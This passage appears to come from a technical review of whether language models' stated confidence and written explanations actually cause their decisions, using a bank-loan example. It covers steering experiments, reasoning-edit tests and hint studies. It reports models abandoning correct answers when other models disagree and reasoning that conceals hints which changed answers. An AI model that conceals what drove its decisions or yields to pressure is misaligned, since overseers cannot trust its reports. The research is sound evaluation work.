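| Grok 4.6 | 16.4 points | 0.823 | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.2 points | 0.751 | 0.737 |

GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned most of its correct answers and reported slightly more confidence afterwards. Average confidence changed by at most 0.079 across all ten models and three conditions, including one with genuine replies from other models, and 24 of the 30 changes were below 0.03. Two models often ran out of space before stating a confidence, so their averages cover only some of the cases.

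The averages combine two groups of cases whose changes in confidence could cancel out. When a model's first answer was wrong, the three replies gave the right one, and GPT-5.6 Luna usually adopted it. If its confidence rose in those cases and fell when it abandoned a right answer, the average might barely change. The paper gives one example in which a model abandons a right answer and reports 0.99 confidence both before and after, but a breakdown by type of change would show whether the averages hide opposite shifts.

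It also isn't irrational for a model to be as sure of a new answer as it was of the old one, particularly after three apparent colleagues have endorsed it. But a loan officer who sees a confidence of 95 can't tell whether the model kept the same decision throughout or just reversed it because another model disagreed. If that matters, the bank's code should compare the first and final decisions and record any change in a separate field.

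### Bets and games

Bets are a natural way to compare beliefs with choices, because the right bet is easy to calculate from the belief. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed them the market's probability and asked them to bet.

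If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market price implies 70%, the model should bet against the event, even though it rates the event as likely, because the price is too high by its own estimate. The bets went in the right direction no more than 79% of the time for any combination of model, betting goal and way of measuring confidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet in the wrong direction in most cases.

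Even if a model learned from the market's price and moved from 60% towards 70%, its estimate would still be below 70%, so it should still bet against. Most of the models also bet correctly on artificial problems such as a fair coin toss, so they could do the arithmetic. Their bets were stable too, with directions under two different betting goals correlating at about 85% to 90%. Something other than the stated probability was therefore guiding the bets consistently. These models are old, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the strongest newer ones would do better.

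Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they defended their confident answers more often than their doubtful ones. They scored this from −1 to +1, where +1 means that higher confidence always went with a firmer defense. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, which means it was more likely to give up an answer when its confidence was higher. They measured confidence from token probabilities and repeated sampling, not from the models' own reports. When the prompt also required the models to state their confidence, most became more consistent. Asking for confidence therefore had a useful effect, but the bank would need a removal test to see whether the same happens in its own system.

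The size of a bet can be a measure of confidence. In a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet an invented currency on whether other models would answer questions correctly. Predictions backed by 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and those backed by under 1,000 were right about 74% of the time. These results don't show whether a stated percentage would have indicated accuracy as well as bet size did.

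In games, a model also has to infer its opponent's intentions. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models repeatedly play a simple game with two options against an opponent who chose according to fixed probabilities. The researchers estimated each model's belief about the opponent from its internal activity and worked out the best move given that belief. Playing that move would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. The models also made poor use of the beliefs they stated in words.

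Part of the explanation was simply that the models tended to favor one of the letters that labelled the options. Writing the estimated beliefs into the prompt changed the models' play a great deal but didn't reliably improve it. Checking only whether decisions change is therefore not enough to test a field, because a confidence score can strongly affect a model's choices without improving them.

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a version of chess in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and one of them was.

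That result concerns calibration. A model that attacks the piece it believes to be royal is acting on its belief, even if the belief is wrong. Joshi measured this consistency separately, using 91 captures made on turns when the model had named at least two candidates. In 73.6% of them, the model captured a piece it hadn't named, about the rate expected if its captures were unrelated to its list. In one game, it gave two pieces a 70% and a 20% chance of being royal, captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be royal.

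Chess players have many reasons to capture a piece, so capturing one that wasn't listed isn't necessarily a contradiction. The prompt also asked only for the most likely candidates, and the captured piece could have narrowly missed the list. Joshi ran the full set of measurements on only this model, which another benchmark had ranked the worst calibrated of 15. In four other setups, with 8 to 24 confident captures each, those captures were right between 14% and 50% of the time.

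### Asking for the confidence together or separately

Joshi's model gave its belief and its move in the same response. Yamin and colleagues, Smolin and Wilder, and Pal and colleagues asked for the confidence and the choice in separate requests. This prevents the two from influencing each other, but a model that reasons before answering may reason differently each time.

Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five times without committing to a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probabilities also predicted decisions better, sometimes much better, when both came after the same piece of reasoning.

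A tester who uses separate requests may therefore find mismatches that wouldn't exist within a single record. If the model's reasoning happens to cover the missing payslips in one request but not in the other, its confidence and its decision won't match, even if each follows sensibly from the reasoning before it.

When the bank audits the confidence field, it should take the score and the decision from the same record, because the loan officer and the routing code receive both from a single run. Separate requests are better for learning whether the model assesses an applicant consistently, but the bank should repeat each one several times to distinguish a real gap between confidence and decision from ordinary variation in either.

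## Measuring and changing confidence inside the model

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that one assessment inside the model shapes both its stated probabilities and its decisions. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for such an assessment and change it directly.

### Why outside tests aren't enough

Suppose the bank moves the confidence field ahead of the decision and finds that low scores are nearly always followed by "decline". As with the auditor's spreadsheet, more records can't show whether the low scores cause the rejections or one internal state causes both. Testing harder applications wouldn't settle the question either, because they would lower the scores and increase rejections in either case.

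Overwriting the score tests only whether the written score affects the decision. If the decision stays the same, uncertainty inside the model may still have affected it. The tester can't set that uncertainty from outside the model while keeping the application the same.

Activation steering gets around this. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it represents the token as a list of thousands of numbers. A researcher averages these lists over cases where the model was confident, does the same for cases where it was unsure, and subtracts:

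v = average when confident − average when unsure

The result, v, is a steering vector. Adding it to the model's activity on a new question should make the model behave as if it were more confident, and subtracting it should do the opposite. If either intervention changes how often the model abstains, something in v affects abstention.

Mediation analysis estimates how much of that effect passes through confidence. Let a be the effect of steering on some measure of confidence, b the effect of that measure on the choice at a given steering strength, and c the total effect of steering on the choice. Then:

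share passing through confidence = (a × b) / c

### Four phases of one experiment

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, combined both methods.

In phase 1, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to abstain. The models gave only the answer's number, without reasoning first. The researchers recorded the token probability of each answer, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on 1,000 other questions. In a separate request, they showed the model its answer and asked it to state its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They measured confidence before giving the models the option to abstain because a later measurement might already reflect the decision to abstain.

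Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token probability from phase 1 predicted whether it would abstain about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how much Wikipedia covered the subject. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers took token probability into account.

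The team tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. The results therefore come from models that abstain fairly often when a prompt encourages it.

Phase 3 was the steering experiment on Gemma 3 27B. To build the steering vector, the researchers took questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the abstain option available. They ranked these by margin, meaning the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They then chose 25 questions from the 75 with the largest margins and 25 from the 75 with the smallest, so that both groups had a similar mix of answers 1 to 4. Without this balancing, the vector might have encoded a preference for a particular option, such as option 3. Using only correct answers kept it from encoding the difference between right and wrong answers.

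They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions, just before it gave its answer. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

Low-confidence steering made Gemma abstain more often without making it much better at choosing when to abstain. It was correct on 59.2% of the questions it still answered, compared with 53.7% under high-confidence steering. Correct answers fell from about 50% to 20% of all questions, so roughly half of the extra abstentions replaced answers that would have been correct.

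### What the 71% means

The mediation analysis measured confidence as the shift in probability from abstaining to the best real answer. In the version that controlled for question difficulty, each unit of steering strength increased this measure by 0.1073 (a). The measure's effect on abstention was −5.5578 (b), and steering's total effect was −0.8400 (c), both on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for yes/no outcomes. This gives:

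(0.1073 × −5.5578) / −0.8400 = 0.710, or 71.0%

Without the control for difficulty, the share was 67.1%. Changes in how Gemma turned a given confidence into a choice carried 26.2% of the effect. The remaining direct effect was −0.32 out of −0.82, or 39%. The three shares add up to about 132% because, as the researchers explain, effects on this scale don't sum exactly.

A more serious problem is that the measure of confidence is very close to the choice itself. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained when abstaining was more probable than any of the four answers. The analysis measured confidence by the change in the gap between those same probabilities. The finding that steering works through this gap therefore largely means that steering changes the model's choice by changing which option is most probable. This makes the 71% weaker evidence than it seems for a separate,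 earlier state of confidence.

It is also unclear what the vector contained. The average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in the confident group and 0.27 in the unsure group, so the vector could carry a general inclination to abstain as well as uncertainty about the answer. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) show in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* that a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, probably has such an inclination. They built three vectors, each from pairs of questions that differed in one respect: whether they were ambiguous, concerned something fictional, or were harmful. Vectors built for one reason to abstain also changed how often the model abstained for the others, while random vectors had no effect. A vector can therefore make a model decline a question without making it less sure of the answer.

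The steering result still shows that Gemma's abstentions depend on internal activity that differs between confident and unsure cases. It is less certain whether that activity is confidence in the ordinary sense.

### Giving the model a threshold

Phase 4 changed the rule for when to answer instead of the model's confidence. The prompt told the model to privately rate the chance that its answer was right, from 0 to 100. The model was to answer if the rating was above a threshold T, and otherwise to choose option 5, which meant asking a better-informed model. T ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

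GPT-4o abstained more as T rose. Its confidence from phase 1 and the threshold had about equally strong effects. From the fitted results, the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain was roughly:

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

If a model followed the instruction exactly, its switching point T would equal its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's switching point was about 46%. At 50% confidence, the formula gives a negative T, so GPT-4o usually abstained whatever the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that the model abstained on 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%. GPT-4o responded to the threshold but applied a much stricter rule than the one in the prompt.

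With the original prompt, Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions at thresholds below 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, tested them, and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. With that wording, confidence and threshold both predicted Gemma's abstentions.

### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

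Most of these results concern token probability, but a confidence field contains a stated number. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated where that number comes from. A model might compute it from the question and answer only when asked, or it might form an assessment as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve it later.

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. At the line break, the model had not yet seen the request for a rating. If changing the model's activity there changes the rating, that activity must already contain some assessment.

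| Intervention | At the line break | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Add a high- or low-confidence vector | Rating rises or falls, most strongly at layers 21–25 | Rating rises or falls, most strongly at layers 30–35 |
| Blank out the answer, then restore the original activity at this one position | Rating partly recovers | Rating recovers almost completely |
| Replace the activity with an average over many questions | Ratings partly disrupted | Ratings partly disrupted |
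| Insert activity from a question with the opposite confidence | Rating moves towards that question's rating | Same, but at later layers |

None of these interventions worked at the token directly after the line break, so the effects depend on where the model is disturbed. In the control swaps, inserting activity from another question with similar confidence caused some disruption, but swaps between high and low confidence moved the ratings further, and in the expected direction. The line break must therefore hold information about confidence, not just about the answer's content.

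The researchers also cut connections between positions to see which earlier text each one used. With a short prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. This is evidence against the model computing its confidence only when asked. With the original, longer prompt, blocking access to the line break made no difference. The information may have travelled through the instructions in between, but the experiment doesn't prove this. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the main route rather than the only one.

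The stored assessment contains more information than token probabilities do. Activity at the line break explained 38% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. The line break played a similar role with other question sets, in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering.

This suggests that in the bank's original record, where the confidence comes after the decision, the model reads its own "decline", assesses it, and then turns that assessment into the 80. If so, the decision is one of the causes of the number, and a tester who replaced "decline" with "approve" should expect the number to change.

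Steering Gemma just before it answered had no effect on its later confidence rating, but Kumaran, Daw and colleagues changed the same model's abstentions by steering at that position. It may therefore be possible to change whether Gemma abstains without changing the confidence it states. The two studies used different vectors and questions, so confirming this would require testing both effects in a single experiment.

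### What stated confidence predicts

A model's assessment of its answer might estimate whether the answer is right, or it might be closer to a readiness to stand by it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tried to distinguish the two. Each model first answered a question. A second request showed it the answer and asked for its confidence, without mentioning abstention. A third showed it the question and answer again, but not the stated confidence, and asked whether to commit to the answer by showing it to a user or to abstain.

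Kumaran measured prediction with AUROC. For correctness, this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the later choice, it compares an answer the model committed to with one it withheld. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The decision-truth gap is the difference between the two:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for the commit-or-abstain choice − AUROC for correctness

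A positive gap means that the confidence predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. Four models that answered without reasoning each took two sets of questions, which gave eight gaps per measure:

| Measure of confidence | Range of gaps | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, in ten labelled classes | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated, as a number from 0 to 100 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
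| Token probability | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for numbers excludes one case in which over 98% of the scores were 100. Results were similar for four reasoning models on four sets of questions. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of those 16 cases, with a median of +0.16.

A gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence is a poor estimate of correctness. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 90%, and 90 are right. It gives another 100 a confidence of 60%, and 60 are right. It commits to the first group and withholds the second. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and predicts the choice with an AUROC of 1. But some of the 90% answers are wrong and most of the 60% answers are right, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.70. The gap of 0.30 is larger than any in the table.

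Kumaran tested this explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have been mostly noise. For the labelled ratings, the remainder still predicted the commit-or-abstain choice in all eight cases, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.77, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. Stated confidence therefore seems to contain something that is related to the choice but not to whether the answer is correct.

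This might be partly because the two requests are similar. Both show the model a finished answer and ask it to assess that answer, whereas the token probability is taken as the model answers. The prompt's warning to be careful doesn't explain the result. When Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on one set of questions fell from 72% to 35%, but the pattern persisted.

### A shared state rather than a causal report

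Kumaran then examined the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B right after the answer, before the prompt about abstaining appeared. A probe, a simple statistical model trained to read information from this activity, predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. A probe at the end of the question, before the answer options, predicted the commit-or-abstain choice with an AUROC of 0.68, so most of the information about that choice appeared later.

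A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it, so Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 with two vectors. One came from answers with high and low stated confidence, and the other from answers with high and low token probability. The vectors overlapped, so Kumaran removed the part of each that pointed in the direction of the other. Steering towards low confidence with the rest of the stated-confidence vector made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Steering with the rest of the token-probability vector also changed how often the model abstained.

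This steering result is stronger than the earlier one in one way, because Kumaran built the vectors before abstention came up. But the model's activity right after the answer already predicted the choice to abstain very well, so a vector built from that activity could again reflect both a readiness to commit or abstain and an assessment of the answer. Kumaran interprets stated confidence as partly a report of this readiness.

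Kumaran claims that the stated confidence and the later choice both reflect a shared internal state, and that a vector derived from this state can change the choice. Kumaran explicitly does not claim that the stated confidence causes the choice. Of the four possible relations between a field and a decision, this is a common cause. A loan officer could use such a confidence score to predict whether the model will stand by its decision, but it would be a weaker guide to whether the decision is right.

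### Why RiskEval found so little response

RiskEval, the test by Wang and colleagues, seems to contradict all this, since its models kept answering almost every question however large the penalty for a wrong answer. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Kumaran and colleagues, phase 4 | Wang and colleagues | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the prompt states | A threshold | A penalty, from which the model must infer a threshold | A threshold and the score for abstaining |
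| Questions | Factual, four options | Expert questions, graduate science, school maths | Factual, short answers |
| Models | Four large models, answering without reasoning | Ten models, some of which reason first | Twelve versions of four small open models |
| Abstention as the threshold rises | Rises | Hardly changes | Hardly changes or falls |

Moon's results suggest that saving the model a step of arithmetic can't fully explain the effect of an explicit threshold, at least for small models. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

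Moon's prompt gave a candidate answer, the probability that it was right, and the threshold, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Larger models may do better, as GPT-4o did in phase 4. But none of these experiments tested the same model on the same questions both with an explicit threshold and with only a penalty, so the benefit of stating the threshold remains a conjecture.

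Several experiments show directly that wording matters, because they changed it within a single model. Gemma 3 hardly responded to thresholds until the instructions were paraphrased, and Moon's extra line more than quadrupled abstention. Wording can also determine whether an internal change affects behavior. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about video, steering Qwen3-VL-8B towards abstention had almost no effect under a standard prompt, where abstention on answerable questions rose from 0% to 1%. Under a more guided prompt, it rose from 11% to 54%. The effect of the prompt was specific to that family of models.

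RiskEval's basic prompt told models to "Provide your best answer in your own words", which may have encouraged answering, whereas the prompt in Kumaran and colleagues' phase 2 encouraged caution. Neither team tried the other's wording, though this would be easy to do. RiskEval's models kept answering even when the prompt told them to abstain if unsure, so the lack of such an instruction can't by itself explain the contrast. Phase 4 also had models choose an answer, rate it, and compare the rating with the threshold as separate steps. Moon cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues in which models made better choices when the prompt split the decision into steps like these.

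The effects of the models and questions are harder to judge. The two experiments had no models in common, although both tested versions of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next. RiskEval's models may have learned in training to attempt hard exam questions regardless of the scoring rule. Reasoning doesn't obviously explain the difference. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on decision-making in robots, cites evidence that stating the consequences of errors helps mainly models that reason, but RiskEval's reasoning models also failed to abstain.

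The results also conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Suppose a model should abstain on 200 of 500 applications but abstains on only the 20 with the lowest confidence. Confidence then fully determines which applications the model sends to a person, but the model still decides 180 that it should have sent. Kumaran and colleagues mostly tested whether confidence predicts which questions a model abstains on, while RiskEval tested whether the model abstains often enough for the stakes. Kumaran and colleagues also dropped a model that seldom abstained and chose a prompt that made another abstain more, whereas Wang and colleagues kept models that almost never abstained.

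A model's internal uncertainty could therefore influence its decisions under one prompt and have almost no visible effect under another. A published steering result can't replace a test with the bank's own prompt.

### What steering can't show about the written field

In the first Kumaran study, the models wrote no confidence rating when they chose whether to abstain. They output only a single digit, and in phase 4 they were told not to write down their rating. In the second, the stated confidence came from an earlier request and wasn't in the prompt when the model made its choice. Steering therefore changed decisions with no written score present. This is good evidence that an internal state can affect a decision without being written in the confidence field, but it doesn't show whether a written score would also have an effect.

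A bank with access to its model's internal activity could test both. The confidence field has to come before the decision, and the steering has to begin only after the model has written the score, because otherwise the score would change too. The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

| Change | Score in the record | Refusals in 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 420 |
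| None, run again | Original | 423 |
| Random vector of the same size, added after the score | Original | 424 |
| Low-confidence vector, added after the score | Original | 560 |
| Score overwritten, no steering | 50 on every record | 426 |

Here, the vector causes about 140 more refusals without changing the written scores, and overwriting the scores has almost no effect. The bank would learn that something related to low confidence causes refusals and that the written score has little effect on them. It should also compare the decisions case by case, as in a removal test. If overwriting the scores had caused the extra refusals and the vector had not, the written score would be influencing the decision.

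Most companies can't run this experiment on a model they rent, because the provider doesn't let them change the model's internal activity. They can still overwrite the score if the provider lets them supply the beginning of the model's output, or if they ask for the decision in a second request that includes the overwritten score.

Steering is also less well tested on models that reason at length before they decide. Kumaran and colleagues applied it at a single position, just before a one-digit answer, and say it is still an open question whether it works when uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning. Because that reasoning is written out, a tester who can edit it can instead change the text and see whether the decision changes.

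## Testing whether the stated explanation produced the decision

Editing text that a model wrote can show whether its decision depends on that text only if the text came before the decision, as the explanation does in the bank's record. An explanation written after the decision can still be faithful, just as a person can truthfully explain a choice after making it. To test an explanation like that, the bank would have to change the application and check whether the new decision is the one the explanation implies.

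Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they start the record. The explanation field may only summarize a choice the model made in the CoT, so the tester should edit the CoT itself if the provider allows it.

### Editing the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first four edits in this table. The transplant appears in a 2026 experiment on AI agents. The last column gives the expected result if the model bases its decision on the content of the explanation.

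| Edit | Applied to the loan explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Keep only the part about debt payments | Some decisions change |
| Insert an error | Change 41% to 14% | More approvals |
| Paraphrase | "Two-fifths of the applicant's income goes on debts…" | Decisions stay the same |
| Replace with filler | A row of dots of the same length | Decisions are no better than with no explanation |
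| Transplant | Use another applicant's explanation | Decisions follow the transplanted text |

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer each time. In a second test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. The table shows four of the eight sets. The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over all positions of the cut or the mistake.

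| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic exam questions | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| General academic knowledge | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model's answers depended heavily on its reasoning in algebra and hardly at all in easy science. On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but cutting it short changed about a quarter of the answers. So accuracy can stay almost the same while individual decisions change, as in the bank's removal test.

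Filler didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing barely lowered it. This is evidence that reasoning doesn't help merely by giving the model extra processing while it writes, or by letting it hide information in its choice of words. Each test addresses only one kind of failure, so reasoning that passes all of them could still leave something out.

Larger models relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could already answer more of the questions without reasoning.

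More recent results also suggest that task difficulty matters. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026; not the Jia and Wu who devised the metadata audit) took questions that small models had answered correctly, altered one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B answered 86.5% of school maths problems correctly, and an inserted error carried through to its answer 3.9% of the time. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it answered 57.9% correctly, and inserted errors carried through 40.9% of the time.

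Jia and Mu had first tested school maths problems only with altered numbers and harder tasks only with misleading sentences, so they also ran the missing combinations. Misleading sentences carried through 6.5% of the time on school maths, and altered numbers 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic. They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error. But misleading sentences carried through only about a fifth of the time on the same harder arithmetic, so the kind of error can matter a lot too. The bank should test both false figures and false judgments.

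If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the error, or it may have noticed and corrected it. Jia and Mu used another model to sort these cases, and the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. In the loan case, the prompt still contains the application with the right figure, so a model that reads "14%", checks the application and still declines is working correctly.

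In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which covers several languages, paraphrasing changed 16% of answers, twice as many as adding mistakes did, although paraphrasing is meant to be harmless. Lanham and colleagues measured only accuracy after paraphrasing, which can hide changes in individual answers that cancel out. Paraphrasing can also alter far more text than a single mistake does. *The Reliance Hypothesis* concludes that these edits clearly measure only how much an answer depends on the specific text, which is not enough to show whether the text is faithful.

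Two refinements make the results easier to interpret. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures the drop in the probability of the original answer, so if an edit lowers "decline" from 0.94 to 0.70, the score is 0.24 even though the decision stays the same. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) designs each intervention to have a known target answer and counts only decisions that change to that answer. For example, changing 41% to 14% should turn refusals into approvals. If it turns just as many approvals into refusals, the edit has probably only disrupted the model.

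### When the choice settles

Cutting the reasoning at many points also shows when a model settles on its choice. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. On each turn, the model saw a map, reasoned, and moved one square.

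For 1,276 of these decisions, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model pick a move immediately. They defined commitment as the point after which this forced choice never changed. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the preferred move changed six times on average before commitment. In 753 decisions, the model explicitly stated its choice of move in the text. The forced choice had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

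So about half of the reasoning typically came after the choice had settled, and cutting it would not have changed the move. Different text could still have changed the move. In 396 tests, Okcu and colleagues combined the map from one decision with the opening of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move. Depending on where they cut the reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had originally gone with the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that had originally gone with the map.

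When the researchers added a single sentence saying that the runner-up move was correct, the model switched to that move every time if the probability of the eventual move had been below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability had been at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Edits to the model's internal activity had much less effect. Steering towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random change of the same size did. Replacing all the activity at one layer over the last 12 tokens of the reasoning with activity from another decision redirected the model's decision in 20.8% of cases.

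This comparison gives the text an advantage, because a transplanted passage can be much longer than 12 tokens and can describe a different position in the maze. Kumaran and colleagues changed a model's abstentions by steering at a single position, so internal edits aren't weak in general. The bank would face a similar problem with transplants, because another applicant's explanation includes that applicant's debts, and a model that follows it may just be accepting false facts about the case.

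The "gap" in the paper's title is the value the model loses by not choosing the best move given what it seems to believe about the maze. Okcu and colleagues estimated the beliefs from internal activity and the values from the model's moves. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, so reasoning seems to have made the moves more consistent with the beliefs, even though the estimated beliefs became less precise. The gap estimate is rough because the value estimates predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions.

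### A hint test at the bank

Editing an explanation can show that it affected a decision, but not what the explanation left out. In a hint test, the tester plants an influence they control and checks whether the explanation mentions it. This works for explanations written before or after the decision.

Suppose the bank takes 1,000 applications that its model approved. It runs them again unchanged, and once more with a line added to each file: "Branch manager's note: I expect we will decline this one." The note contains no facts about the applicant and shouldn't count. Without it, 20 approvals become refusals on the second run. With it, 170 do, so the note is probably responsible for about 150 of them. The bank then reads the explanations from the run with the note (all figures are invented):

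| Decision with the note | Gives the note as a reason | Only mentions it | Doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became "decline" | 45 | 15 | 110 | 170 |
| Stayed "approve" | 0 | 250 | 580 | 830 |

The model disclosed the note's influence in 45 of the roughly 150 decisions the note changed, or 30%. Dividing by all 170 changed decisions would give 26%, but that total includes decisions that changed by chance, where the model had no influence to disclose. Counting every mention of the note as disclosure would raise the figure from 30% to 40%. However, a mention is poor evidence of influence, because explanations mentioned the note almost as often when the decision stayed the same (30%) as when it changed (35%).

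Many of the remaining explanations might cite debt payments of 41% of income, but the same debts were in the file when the model approved the loan, so the debts alone can't explain the change.

The 30% applies only to this note, not to the model's ordinary explanations. A model that always disclosed the manager's note might never disclose the influence of an applicant's postcode. The test also needs a hint that changes enough decisions. If 25 decisions had changed with the note and 20 without it, the bank would have had almost no effect of the note to check the explanations against.

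### How often models disclose hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Turpin's team gave models biased prompts, such as ones that included an answer from a supposed expert. The bias changed the answers, but the reasoning didn't mention it. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if similar questions lead to different answers and nothing in the reasoning accounts for the difference, the answer can't depend on the stated reasoning alone.

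Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason before answering. By Young's account, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models tended to write longer reasoning when they concealed a hint than when they disclosed it, so longer reasoning is not evidence of disclosure.

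Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions, using hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The five kinds of text hint changed 10,276 answers. Young scored the reasoning in two ways. One used a judge model to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other used a keyword search to accept any reasoning that contained telltale words, and three other models to judge the rest.

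| Hint | Disclosed, according to the judge model | Disclosed, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
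| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Almost all the reasoning influenced by the professor's opinion mentioned it, but the judge model found that only about half gave it as a reason for the answer. An explanation could likewise mention the branch manager's note without giving it as a reason. On the judge's measure, rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its figure in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints and a broader definition of disclosure may partly explain the increase. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the wording of the hint and the scoring rule.

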